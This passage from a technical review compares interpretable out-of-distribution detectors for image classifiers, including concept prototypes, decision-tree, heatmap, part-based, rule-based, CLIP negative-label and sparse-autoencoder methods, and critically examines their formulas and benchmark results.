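Dreyer and colleagues also tested six ways of computing concept scores. In each run they fitted prototypes to eight ImageNet classes from the same animal family, such as terriers, and measured how well the likelihood separated these from five other classes in that family. This is closer to near-OOD detection, but the network had learned all of these classes during training, and they left out the five outlier classes only when fitting the prototypes.

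They also measured how sparse and how stable the prototypes are. A sparse prototype concentrates its relevance on few concepts, which makes it easier to read. A stable prototype changes little when fitted to a different part of the training data. The table shows their results averaged over the three networks, and higher is better in every column.

| Concept scores | Sparseness | Outlier AUROC | Stability |
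|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 36.9 | 77.5 | 92.8 |
| Input times gradient | 36.4 | 73.9 | 88.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 31.3 | 71.5 | 94.6 |
| Relevance propagation, mixed rules | 19.3 | 69.0 | 98.7 |
| Mean activation | 15.9 | 58.9 | 96.8 |
| Maximum activation | 7.3 | 56.4 | 99.2 |

The six methods rank in the same order on sparseness and on outlier detection. The prototypes that were easiest to read were also the best at detecting outliers, which contradicts the idea that a detector must use more information than a person can follow. Sparseness may not be the cause, because relevance leaves out whatever did not affect the predicted class, and that could both improve detection and make the vectors sparser. The AUROC figures are low partly because they are averaged over all layers, and early layers did worse.

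The least sparse scores gave the most stable prototypes, and the two sparsest gave the least stable ones. A user might find a short list of concepts easy to read but still have reason to distrust it if another sample of training images would have produced a different list.

The number of prototypes involves a similar choice. When Dreyer and colleagues used more prototypes, outlier detection and sparseness improved but stability fell. More prototypes also give a person more to examine. A single prototype for the class "fireboat" showed a boat spraying a little water, while four prototypes showed boats with and without fountains of various strengths, which was a more accurate picture of what the network had learned. To check faithfulness, they removed the most relevant concepts according to the closest prototype and measured how far the class logit fell. Adding prototypes helped when they removed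 only the top 10% of concepts, which a user is likely to see, but made no significant difference when they removed all the concepts in turn.

### Using the explanation to find faults

A faithful explanation can show that a detector accepted an image for a bad reason. One network in the PCX tests classified a blurry photograph of a scene as a Windsor tie, and PCX accepted it as ID. Blur was the most important concept for both the photograph and the Windsor tie prototype. Many of the training pictures of ties were low-resolution, so the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie. A heatmap would not have singled out any part of the photograph.

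The same case shows a limit of this kind of detector. PCX measures whether the classifier reached its answer in the usual way, so a faulty decision looks normal if the usual way is faulty. The prototypes for "carton" gave high relevance to a Chinese watermark that covered many of the training images. A new picture with that watermark and no carton could closely resemble them. Dreyer and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the prototypes once before using them to check new predictions.

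In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied PCX to drone photographs of floods, using one network that outlined flooded areas and another that located cars. For the car detector, they fitted four prototypes, which turned out to represent white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry prototype covered 11% of the training examples, and its concept use was almost the opposite of the average, so a detection assigned to it deserves less trust.

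In one case, the car network mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX marked the detection as an outlier because the concept for the side windows of white vehicles was much more relevant than in the closest prototype. An emergency worker could use this kind of explanation, but this is a single chosen example. Heydari and colleagues did not measure how often PCX catches such mistakes or how often it flags real cars. Their tests of the explanations showed that the relevant concepts affected the network's output.

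### Two simpler scores

Some detectors count as interpretable because their calculation is short. Fu and colleagues derive theirs from the overlap index, the area that two probability distributions have in common. Computing this area is hard with many features, so they use an upper bound on it that needs only means and counts. With a single new input $x$ on one side and a set of ID samples on the other, the bound becomes a score:

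$$S_{\text{OI}}(x)=1-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert}{2r}-\max_j\frac{r-r_j}{2r}\,\big|g_j(x)-\bar g_j\big|$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the ID samples and $r$ is the length of the longest vector. The method divides all vectors into about a hundred bands by length. For band $j$, $r_j$ is the length of the longest vector, $g_j(x)$ is 1 if the input falls in the band and 0 if not, and $\bar g_j$ is the share of ID samples in the band. The score starts at 1 and decreases with the input's distance from the mean and with how unusual its length is.

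Suppose $r=10$ and an input lies 4 units from the mean, so the first penalty is 4/20 = 0.2. If the input's length puts it in a band with $r_j=5$ that contains 10% of the ID samples, and no other band gives a larger value, the second penalty is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The score is then 1 − 0.2 − 0.225 = 0.575, which a person could check by hand.

The detector was not accurate on raw pixels. With one CIFAR-10 class as ID and the other nine as OOD, its AUROC averaged 68.0%, slightly above the deep detectors that Fu and colleagues trained on the same pixels. It rose to 96.2% when they used features from a network trained on ImageNet and subtracted the mean of 100 images drawn from the ID and OOD data together. Subtracting this mean uses OOD images, which most detectors do not use. In a separate test with features from pretrained networks and ten ID images per class, the detector averaged 96.1% on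 CIFAR-10, compared with 90.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 92.3% for energy.

The overlap score is thus an interpretable rule, but its accuracy on images depends on a deep network whose unnamed features are not interpretable. It comes closer to combining good performance with interpretable features on small tables of data. It averaged 97.7% on four such datasets, including one with four measurements of iris flowers. Even there, the score reduces the measurements to a distance and a length, so users can't tell from it which measurement was unusual, such as petal length.

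Decision trees keep the variables separate. A tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions about single variables until each input reaches an end point, called a leaf. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, train many trees on ID data and record which leaf each test input reaches in each tree. The distance between two inputs is the share of trees in which they reach different leaves. An input's score is its average distance to the other $M-1$ inputs in the test batch:

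$$S_{\text{tree}}(x)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{x'\neq x}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\big[T_\ell(x)\neq T_\ell(x')\big]$$

$T_\ell(x)$ is the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of trees. The trees learned to split the region where the ID data lie, so ID inputs scatter over many leaves and score close to 1. OOD inputs tend to fall on the same side of every split, reach the same leaves and score lower.

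This works only if the OOD inputs arrive together. Shen and colleagues drew 500 test inputs at a time from each dataset. If a single OOD input arrived among 499 ID inputs, the others would be scattered over many leaves, and its average distance to them would be high, as it would be for an ID input. The score can show that a whole batch has changed, for instance when a hospital starts receiving a different group of patients, but it is poorly suited to flagging one unusual patient.

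The detector's AUROC was between 97.4% and 100% on tables of data about bank customers, diabetes patients and electricity prices. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it averaged 99.1% over six OOD datasets, against 91.9% for energy. With CIFAR-100 as ID, it averaged 94.2%, against 79.6% for energy. But Shen and colleagues state in an appendix that in the CIFAR experiments, unlike the others, they fitted the trees on OOD data as well as ID data. A fairer comparison is with a version of energy that was also trained with extra OOD images, which scored 98.9% with CIFAR-10 and 88.5% with CIFAR-100.

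Shen and colleagues call the method interpretable because a person can follow a decision tree. This is partly right for tabular data. Each split uses a named variable, such as a patient's age, so a user can understand the path an input took to its leaf. But the score averages over many trees and depends on where all the other inputs landed, so tracing one path doesn't explain it. For images and text, the trees split on unnamed features from an autoencoder or a word embedding, so the features are no longer interpretable. When Shen and colleagues shuffled the training labels at random, the trees classified worse but detected OOD data about as well, so a split can help detection without marking a real difference between the classes.

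## Detectors built on image regions, named concepts and rules

Images lack named variables like those in a table of patient records, so researchers have built image detectors on regions of the picture, parts of objects, attributes such as colour and shape, and words. Several of these detectors detect far-OOD images as well as standard scores do. But they often need things that standard scores do not, such as OOD training images or handwritten rules, and they miss inputs that their regions, parts, rules or words do not cover.

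### Heatmaps that produce the score

Most heatmaps explain a score that already exists. The detector that Hornauer and Belagiannis (2023), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed produces a heatmap first and averages it to get the score. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, a decoder, to turn the classifier's penultimate features and predicted class into a map the size of the image. A blank map means that the image looks ID:

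$$S_{\text{heat}}(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_k |m_{jk}|$$

Here $m_{jk}$ is the value of the map at pixel $j$ in colour channel $k$, and $n$ is the number of pixels.

The decoder needs a target map for every training image. For ID images, the target is blank. For each OOD image, Hornauer and Belagiannis searched the classifier's predicted class for the training image with the most similar features, and used the difference between the two images as the target. If the classifier labels a photograph of a lake as a ship, the target is the difference between that photograph and the most similar training image of a ship.

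The table gives AUROC averaged over several OOD datasets, and every detector uses the same backbone. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small images from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Training data, backbone | Heatmap | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Energy | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.5 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.4 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 51.9 |
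| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 86.7 | 79.3 | 73.5 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 86.0 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 85.3 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 85.5 |

The heatmap detector performed best in four of the five comparisons, but it had the advantage of training on OOD images, which the other detectors did not use. Its decoder trained on 10,000 of them for the CIFAR datasets and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet. For Tiny ImageNet, the OOD training images were photographs of places, and one of the three test sets also consisted of scenes. Detection became considerably worse with fewer than 10,000 OOD training images, especially on WideResNet.

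The maps are less informative than the scores. In all three OOD examples that Hornauer and Belagiannis show for Tiny ImageNet, the response covers the entire picture, so a user learns little except that the image is unusual. The training targets probably encourage this, because two photographs of the same kind of ship differ at most pixels if one ship is further to the left.

The map is faithful to the score, because the score is the map's average, but it may still be a poor guide to the image. The decoder never receives the image, and penultimate features usually contain little information about where things were in it. The decoder would also miss an OOD image whose features resemble those of a training class. For example, with Li and colleagues' classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, an image of a dog could produce a nearly blank map if its features resembled those of cat images.

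*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) presents FCDD, an anomaly detector whose score can be traced to regions of the image. Its network uses only convolution and pooling layers, so each cell of its output grid depends on a limited region of the image. A cell with output $\phi_j$ contributes $\sqrt{\phi_j^2+1}-1$ to the anomaly score. If four cells have outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 3, they contribute 0, 0, 0 and 2.16, so the whole score comes from the fourth cell's region. Training lowers the score for normal images and raises it for a varied collection of other images.

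FCDD is not a post-hoc detector, so its closest comparison is hypersphere classification, which has nearly the same training objective but does not restrict the network's layers. FCDD's average AUROC was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on 30 ImageNet classes, while hypersphere classification reached 0.96 and 0.97. The restriction seems to lower AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, although the figures for hypersphere classification come from an earlier paper and the networks may differ in other ways.

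The local maps showed that a model trained to treat acorns as normal tended to give green and brown areas low anomaly scores, and gave a red barn and white snow high ones. Liznerski and colleagues also used the maps to show that such detectors can rely on watermarks. But because FCDD adds up the scores of separate regions, it could miss an image in which every region looks normal but the whole does not, such as a horse with six legs.

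### Checking for expected parts

Image regions are easy to point to but have no meaning on their own. In *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) instead check whether an image contains the parts usually found in training images, such as the wheels of a car.

Their method uses the last convolutional layer of a trained classifier, which has one feature vector per image region. A part detector is a direction in that feature space. Training makes each part detector respond strongly to a single region of every training image, and different detectors respond to different regions. This requires no OOD images or part labels. People interpret a part detector by looking at the regions it responds to, as they do with Choi and colleagues' concepts.

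For a new image, $H_i(x)$ is the strongest response of part detector $i$ anywhere in the picture. The method compares this with the mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$ of the same quantity on training images, and averages the results over all $p$ part detectors:

$$S_{\text{part}}(x)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(H_i(x)-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}}$$

Suppose a wheel detector has a mean of 10 and a spread of 2. A response of 10 contributes 0.5, a response of 14 contributes 0.88, and a response of 4 contributes 0.05. A user can read the 0.05 as "no wheel found".

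Xu-Darme and colleagues tried six part detectors shared by the whole dataset, and six for each class. They used a ResNet-50 and datasets of bird species, car models, and 101 varied kinds of object (Caltech-101). The table gives the AUROC.

| ID data | OOD data | Shared parts | Parts per class | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Caltech-101 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 96.1 | 94.0 |
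| Birds | Cars | 99.1 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 97.1 |
| Cars | Caltech-101 | 98.4 | 94.0 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Cars | Birds | 99.8 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Caltech-101 | Birds | 71.7 | 69.7 | 87.2 | 83.0 |
| Caltech-101 | Cars | 41.0 | 67.0 | 85.3 | 84.0 |

The parts worked well when all the training images showed the same kind of object. Every bird has a head and wings, but pianos, chairs and faces have no parts in common, so the shared part detectors had nothing consistent to learn. Giving each class its own parts improved the detection of cars, but the AUROC was still far below that of the softmax score. Caltech-101 also contains some birds and cars, which made the last two tests harder for every detector.

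In a second experiment, Xu-Darme and colleagues applied increasing blur, darkening, rotation or noise to the ID images and checked whether the average score fell. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is −1 if the score falls at every step and +1 if it rises at every step. On Caltech-101, the part-based score fell steadily as noise increased (−1.00), while maximum softmax probability showed almost no trend (0.05). On birds, however, the part-based score rose as the images became blurrier, with a correlation of at least +0.95. When they replaced the ResNet-50 with a VGG-19 network, the correlation became about −1, as it should be, so the same method can behave in opposite ways on different backbones.

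This test lets the experimenter control how far each image departs from the training data. But the correlation doesn't measure how much the score falls, so a tiny drop at every step also gives −1. The test also rewards sensitivity to blur, although a slightly blurred bird usually still counts as ID.

The same team extended the method to create CODE in *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (2023). CODE computes a part-based score for every class and weights it by the classifier's probability for that class. In the perturbation test, CODE had the best average correlation at 0.75, compared with 0.69 for ViM and 0.63 for k-NN distance. The signs are adjusted so that higher is better.

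CODE's results on the first version of OpenOOD were weaker. On ImageNet, it had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.6% and a far-OOD AUROC of 84.4%, compared with 80.8% and 98.0% for k-NN distance and 69.3% and 86.2% for maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-10, CODE was within three points of k-NN distance on both kinds of input.

CODE explains a decision by listing which parts of the predicted class are present and which are missing, with a training image to illustrate each part it found. This list leaves out the other classes, although they also affect the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested a score that uses only the predicted class, so that the list would explain it fully. On ImageNet, switching to this score lowered the near-OOD AUROC by 2.9 points and the far-OOD AUROC by 7.1. The team had not yet tested the explanations on users.

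Part detectors trained on cars also responded to similar patterns on a motorcycle, which is OOD but has wheels. The score could also fail when familiar parts are wrongly arranged, because it uses each part's strongest response wherever it occurs. A heap of wheels, headlights and doors in a scrapyard might score as well as a car.

### Rules that an input can break

Parts can occur together without belonging together. A designer who knows how an object's parts or attributes should fit together can write that knowledge down. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024) do this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, using first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties.

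For German traffic signs, three separate neural networks predict the type of sign, its colour and its shape. A reasoning program then compares the three answers with a list of rules, such as

$$\forall x:\ \text{stop}(x)\rightarrow \text{red}(x)\wedge \text{octagon}(x)$$

which says that every stop sign is a red octagon. If the answers break any rule, the detector flags the image. If they satisfy all the rules, the score is a weighted sum of the three networks' maximum softmax probabilities.

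Suppose the networks label a triangular warning sign "stop", "red" and "triangle". These labels break the rule for stop signs, so the detector flags the image whatever the softmax probabilities are. The flag is easy to explain because the image has the label "stop" but a triangular shape.

Suppose the image shows a blue, round cycle-path sign, which is not among the 43 types in the training data. The networks predict "keep right", "blue" and "circle". Real keep-right signs are blue circles, so these predictions break no rule. If the three probabilities are 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99, their average is 0.98, and the detector will probably accept the sign. Kirchheim and colleagues show a similar failure, in which the detector accepted an OOD image as a keep-left sign because the networks had found a blue circle.

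They tested the method on traffic signs, 16 kinds of primate and 33 kinds of fruit. The "no rules" column averages the softmax scores of all the concept networks. The last column adds a network trained on OOD images to recognise, for example, whether an image shows a traffic sign at all. The figures are AUROC.

| ID data | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | ViM | Concepts, no rules | Concepts and rules | With OOD examples |
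|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99.04 | 99.70 | 96.96 | 99.77 | 99.85 | 99.94 |
| Primates | 94.95 | 98.18 | 99.59 | 95.89 | 92.19 | 94.35 |
| Fruits | 96.40 | 99.86 | 99.94 | 98.19 | 98.51 | 99.91 |

The rule-based detector beat the standard scores on traffic signs. It outperformed maximum softmax probability by 0.81 points, but 0.73 of those points came from averaging three networks and only 0.08 from the rules.

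Without a softmax score, the rules had an AUROC of 86.1%. Adding a network that recognises traffic signs raised this to 99.9%, so the rules rejected almost no real signs. An AUROC of 86.1% therefore means that about 28% of the OOD images, which were textures, scenes and everyday objects, satisfied every rule. Random answers would have passed only 2.5% of the time, because 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations of answers are valid. But the networks' answers are not random, and many signs share a colour and shape, such as the round, red-rimmed speed limits. The experiment did not include unfamiliar traffic signs, which would probably pass even more often.

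The traffic-sign rules took little annotation work because regulations fix the colour and shape of each sign, so an image labelled "stop" needs no separate colour label. Few other subjects are so regular. One of the fruit rules is that bananas are yellow, which an unripe banana could break.

AUROC doesn't measure the benefits of writing knowledge down as rules. A safety assessor can read the rules and look for gaps, and an engineer can add a rule without retraining anything. When an image breaks a rule, that rule fully explains the flag, except for how a neural network classified the shape as a triangle. An image that satisfies the rules gets an ordinary softmax score, which has no such explanation.

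### Comparing an image with words

With a vision-language model, a detector can use named concepts without training a network for each one. The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and phrases into vectors. Training on captioned images moves each image's vector closer to its caption's vector. CLIP, the best-known example, can classify an image by comparing it with the class names, even without training on that particular set of classes.

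Maximum concept matching (MCM) turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax and uses the largest one as the score:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_c\frac{e^{\cos(h,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h,t_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $h$ is the image vector, $t_c$ is the vector for the name of class $c$, and the constant $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Like an ordinary classifier, MCM assigns no probability to "none of these".

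NegLabel, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, adds a large list of other words, called negative labels. Its score is the share of the total similarity that belongs to the class names:

$$S_{\text{neg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_c e^{\cos(h,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(h,t_c)/\tau}+\sum_m e^{\cos(h,\tilde t_m)/\tau}}$$

The vectors $\tilde t_m$ represent the negative labels. Jiang and colleagues chose these labels from WordNet, a database of English words, by taking the 10,000 nouns and adjectives least similar to the class names.

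Suppose a detector has animal classes, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "dolphin", 0.28 to the negative label "submarine", and negligible similarity to every other label. With $\tau=0.01$, the score is $e^{30}/(e^{30}+e^{28})$, or 0.88. If the similarity to "submarine" rises to 0.32, the score drops to 0.12. The calculation is simple, and the detector can display the two words.

With ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, four far-OOD datasets and the same CLIP backbone, NegLabel had an average AUROC of 94.2% and MCM 90.8%. Jiang and colleagues also trained CLIP further on ImageNet and applied standard scores to it, with AUROCs of 91.5% for Energy, 91.0% for k-NN distance and 87.8% for ViM. NegLabel had a higher AUROC than all three, although it used no ImageNet training images.

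NegLabel also performed better than MCM when the ID images changed in style. With sketches of ImageNet classes as the ID data, its AUROC was 93.6%, compared with 82.3% for MCM. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in MCM. Jiang and colleagues explain that MCM depends on recognising the right class, whereas NegLabel adds up the scores for all the class names and so is less affected by confusion between them.

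Newer versions mostly change the list of words. CoEvo, from *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026), starts with an existing list, such as NegLabel's, and updates it. The table shows its results on ImageNet in the OpenOOD benchmark, alongside those of two conventional detectors. Those two use other backbones, so small differences mean little.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Classification accuracy |
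|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1 | 84.8 | 66.3 |
| NegLabel | 75.2 | 94.9 | 66.8 |
| AdaNeg | 76.7 | 96.4 | 67.1 |
| CoEvo, from NegLabel's words | 75.4 | 96.5 | 66.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.1 | 92.6 | 81.1 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 96.5 | 76.2 |

The word-based detectors match the conventional ones on far-OOD inputs but trail them on near-OOD inputs. They also classify ID images less accurately, because CLIP was not trained on the ID classes. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports further gains on the benchmark with a detector that needs no training. Near-OOD inputs remain harder to detect. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) wrongly accepted 18% of images in a far-OOD set of textures but 61% in NINCO, a near-OOD set.

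### The missing word

NegLabel has trouble with near-OOD inputs because it selects words that are unlike the class names, which tends to exclude the names of the objects most easily confused with those classes. An image of an unfamiliar fish will match the names of known fish more closely than it matches any of the selected words.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured the effect of this choice. They collected 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's validation set, all showing something outside its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". They kept the scoring formula fixed and changed the negative labels. The table gives the FPR95, averaged over eight vision-language models.

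| Negative labels | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores using class names) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet words unlike the class names | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the classes, from a language model | 58.6% |
| Both lists together | 58.8% |
| The true names of the OOD objects | 13.8% |

The detector in the last row could not be used in practice, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will appear. Its results show that the image vectors usually contain enough information to separate the groups, and that most of the errors come from missing words. The language model's list also worked well by the standards of this dataset. With the best of the eight models, it reached an FPR95 of 51%, while the best of 21 standard detectors on eight conventional backbones reached 64%.

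Accuracy and interpretability can improve together in this case, because adding "Denison barb" to the list helps the detector flag the fish and gives the user a sensible reason for the flag.

### Whether the words explain the score

Several experiments by Jiang and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption, which users will probably make, that the word "submarine" beside a flagged image means the detector matched the image to a submarine. Replacing the selected words with 10,000 random ones lowered the AUROC only from 94.2% to 92.0%, and even 100 random words gave 90.3%. Titles of French Wikipedia articles gave 88.5%, about the same as the 88.2% for English ones.

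The phrase placed before each label also affects the score. The AUROC was 94.2% with "The nice" and 86.5% with "A dark photo of a". The images and candidate words were the same in both tests, so part of the score depends on wording unrelated to the image.

The words seem to act partly as a varied set of reference points for far-OOD images, and many different sets work. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results show that the right name matters a great deal for near-OOD images. A displayed word is a more believable explanation for a near-OOD image, though they did not test whether the best-matching word was the correct name.

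Showing the user one word would also misrepresent how NegLabel's standard version computes its score. It divides the 10,000 words into 100 groups, computes a score with each group, and averages the results. In the submarine example, the group that contains "submarine" gives a score of 0.12, but the other 99 groups give scores close to 1, so the average is about 0.99. A low score therefore requires matches in many groups. Without the groups, one word can explain the score, and the AUROC is only slightly lower, at 93.8% instead of 94.2%.

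Even then, the explanation is only a similarity between two vectors, both produced by opaque encoders. The score of 0.32 might reflect a hull, the surrounding water or something else that often appears in captions about submarines, and the user cannot tell which from the word alone.

### Reasons in sentences

Most detectors use language models to prepare the list of words, although these models can also describe images in full sentences. EOE, for example, prompts a language model to name plausible outliers for a given set of classes. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gets candidate outlier classes from several rounds of conversation with a model that accepts both images and text. The conversation may include reasons for choosing a class, but they don't explain why the detector flagged a particular photograph.

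An earlier detector, ZOC, comes closer to explaining single images. It generates a description of each image and uses the description's words as negative labels. Jiang and colleagues built a stronger version for ImageNet with the multimodal model LLaVA and ChatGPT, but its AUROC was 81.8%, 12 points below NegLabel's. One reason is that descriptions of ID images often contain near-synonyms of the class names. If the description of an Alaskan malamute includes "dog", that word matches the image well and can count as evidence that the image is OOD.

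When a language model explains a score that a detector has already computed, as in Pohland and Tomlin's experiment, the explanation may not reflect how the detector computed it. The rule-based detector avoids this problem because its explanation, that the label was "stop" but the shape was a triangle, comes directly from the calculation.

### The cost of covering more

An engineer who finds a gap in a list of parts, rules or words can extend the list, but this often introduces new errors. Expanding NegLabel's list from 1,000 to 10,000 words raised AUROC from 91.6% to 94.2%, but expanding it to 50,000 lowered AUROC to 92.7%. Longer lists contain more words that happen to fit ID images. Increasing CODE's part detectors from four to six per class slightly improved near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened it on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, even four per class gives an engineer 4,000 learned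 patterns to inspect.

Rules have a similar problem because they depend on several networks being correct at once. If each network is correct 98% of the time and their errors are independent, three networks are all correct for 94% of ID images, and eight are all correct for 85%. A wrong answer can break a rule, and a broken rule overrides the score, so the image stays flagged even if the threshold is lowered. Kirchheim and colleagues prove that adding a rule can never turn a flagged input into an accepted one, so adding rules can make the detector reject more ID images but can't make it accept more OOD images.

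This explains the poor result on primates, where eight networks had to agree on statements such as "every gibbon is an ape". The rules lowered the AUROC from 95.9% to 92.2% by rejecting real primates. But the classifier had misclassified the species of 47% of the rejected primates, compared with 19% of all primates in the test. The benchmark counts all these rejections as errors, though a person relying on the classifier would want many of them.

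## Detectors built on sparse autoencoder features

A list of rules or words covers only what somebody thought to include, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds its list from the classifier's own activations. It re-encodes them as many units, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person can recognise. Two detectors from 2026 compute their scores from such units. On vision transformers, both come close to the best standard detectors, and one beats them on far-OOD images. It is less clear whether sparsity is the reason for these results, or whether the units' labels explain why an image was flagged.

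### From dense features to sparse units

A single feature in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things, so its value means little to a person. A top-k SAE tries to separate them. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector $a$ by a matrix, usually to get a longer vector, then keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from what is left:

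$$z=\text{TopK}_k(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat a$. The vector $z$ is the image's code, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one unit's direction. If the encoder produces (0.2, 3.1, 0.7, 0, 2.4, 0.5) and $k=2$, the code is (0, 3.1, 0, 0, 2.4, 0). The decoder then adds 3.1 times the second unit's direction to 2.4 times the fifth's.

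Because the SAE can use only a few directions for each image, it rebuilds activations best when its directions match properties that recur across many images, so researchers expect its units to be interpretable. But the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction. Unlike the objective in Choi and colleagues' method, it has no term that favours concepts people can recognise.

Some features are recognisable. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) describes a feature that responds to blue feathers. When the researchers suppressed activations in that feature's direction, the classifier's predictions shifted away from blue-feathered species, which is good evidence that the feature affects the classifier's answer.

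Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for such units by training an SAE on each layer of DINOv2, a large vision transformer. They checked whether the ImageNet classes that activate a unit make up a complete category in WordNet, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of about 490,000 units, 479 (about 0.1 per cent) matched a category almost perfectly, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's 61,440 original features. The true share of recognisable units is probably higher, because the test misses units for concepts that cut across WordNet's categories, such as blue feathers or stripes.

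The benefit also depends on the network. Classifying ImageNet images from SAE codes instead of the original features raised DINOv2's accuracy from 83.2% to 83.8%, but lowered a ResNet's from 80.1% to 78.3%.

### SAID: comparing an image with its class's average code

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their post-hoc detector SAID. It works as follows.

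1. Engineers choose several layers of a trained classifier and train one SAE on each layer's activations for the ID training images.
2. They encode all the training images and store the mean code $\mu_{c,l}$ for every class $c$ and layer $l$.
3. For a new image, the classifier predicts a class $\hat c$, and the SAE at each layer produces a code $z_l$.
4. The detector computes the cosine similarity between each code and the predicted class's mean code, then averages over the set of layers $L$.

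$$S_{\text{SAID}}(x)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

Suppose a layer has only four units, for fur, an oval face, grass and wheels, and the mean code for collies is (2, 2, 1, 0). A collie with the code (3, 2, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to this mean. Another image that the classifier labels "collie" has the code (0, 1, 0, 3) and a similarity of 0.21. Its wheels unit adds nothing to the numerator, because collies do not activate that unit, but it increases the code's norm, which is in the denominator. Without the wheels, the similarity would be 0.67.

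A person can follow this rule, and an engineer can calculate exactly how much each unit changed the score. To name the units, Karmacharya and colleagues collected the training images that activate each one most strongly and asked GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, what the images have in common. Their prompt included sample labels, such as "spiders on a spider web" and "vibrant yellow and orange colors".

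The codes in SAID are not very sparse. On ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, SAID uses layers 4, 7, 10 and 13, with 2,048 units at each. It keeps 128 units active at each of the two earlier layers and 384 at each of the two later ones, so 1,024 units contribute to every score, more than the 768 entries in the network's own final feature vector. Karmacharya and colleagues found that detection improved as they raised $k$, the number of units kept active, and levelled off only beyond 448. Accuracy and interpretability conflict here, since a code with ten active units would be far easier to read.

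### How well SAID detects

The table gives results with ImageNet as the ID data, grouped by type of OOD image. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The greyscale sets contain handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and chest X-rays. The first four numeric columns give AUROC, and the last two average over all eight datasets.

| Backbone | Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Greyscale | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
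|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | SAID | 80.0 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 92.4 | 26.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis | 78.9 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 35.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Relative Mahalanobis | 79.9 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 35.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViM | 78.2 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 36.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SAID | 71.4 | 92.4 | 99.0 | 89.6 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Maximum logit | 76.5 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 87.2 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Relative Mahalanobis | 76.5 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 40.3 |
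| ResNet-50 | ViM | 72.0 | 91.9 | 98.4 | 89.3 | 29.3 |

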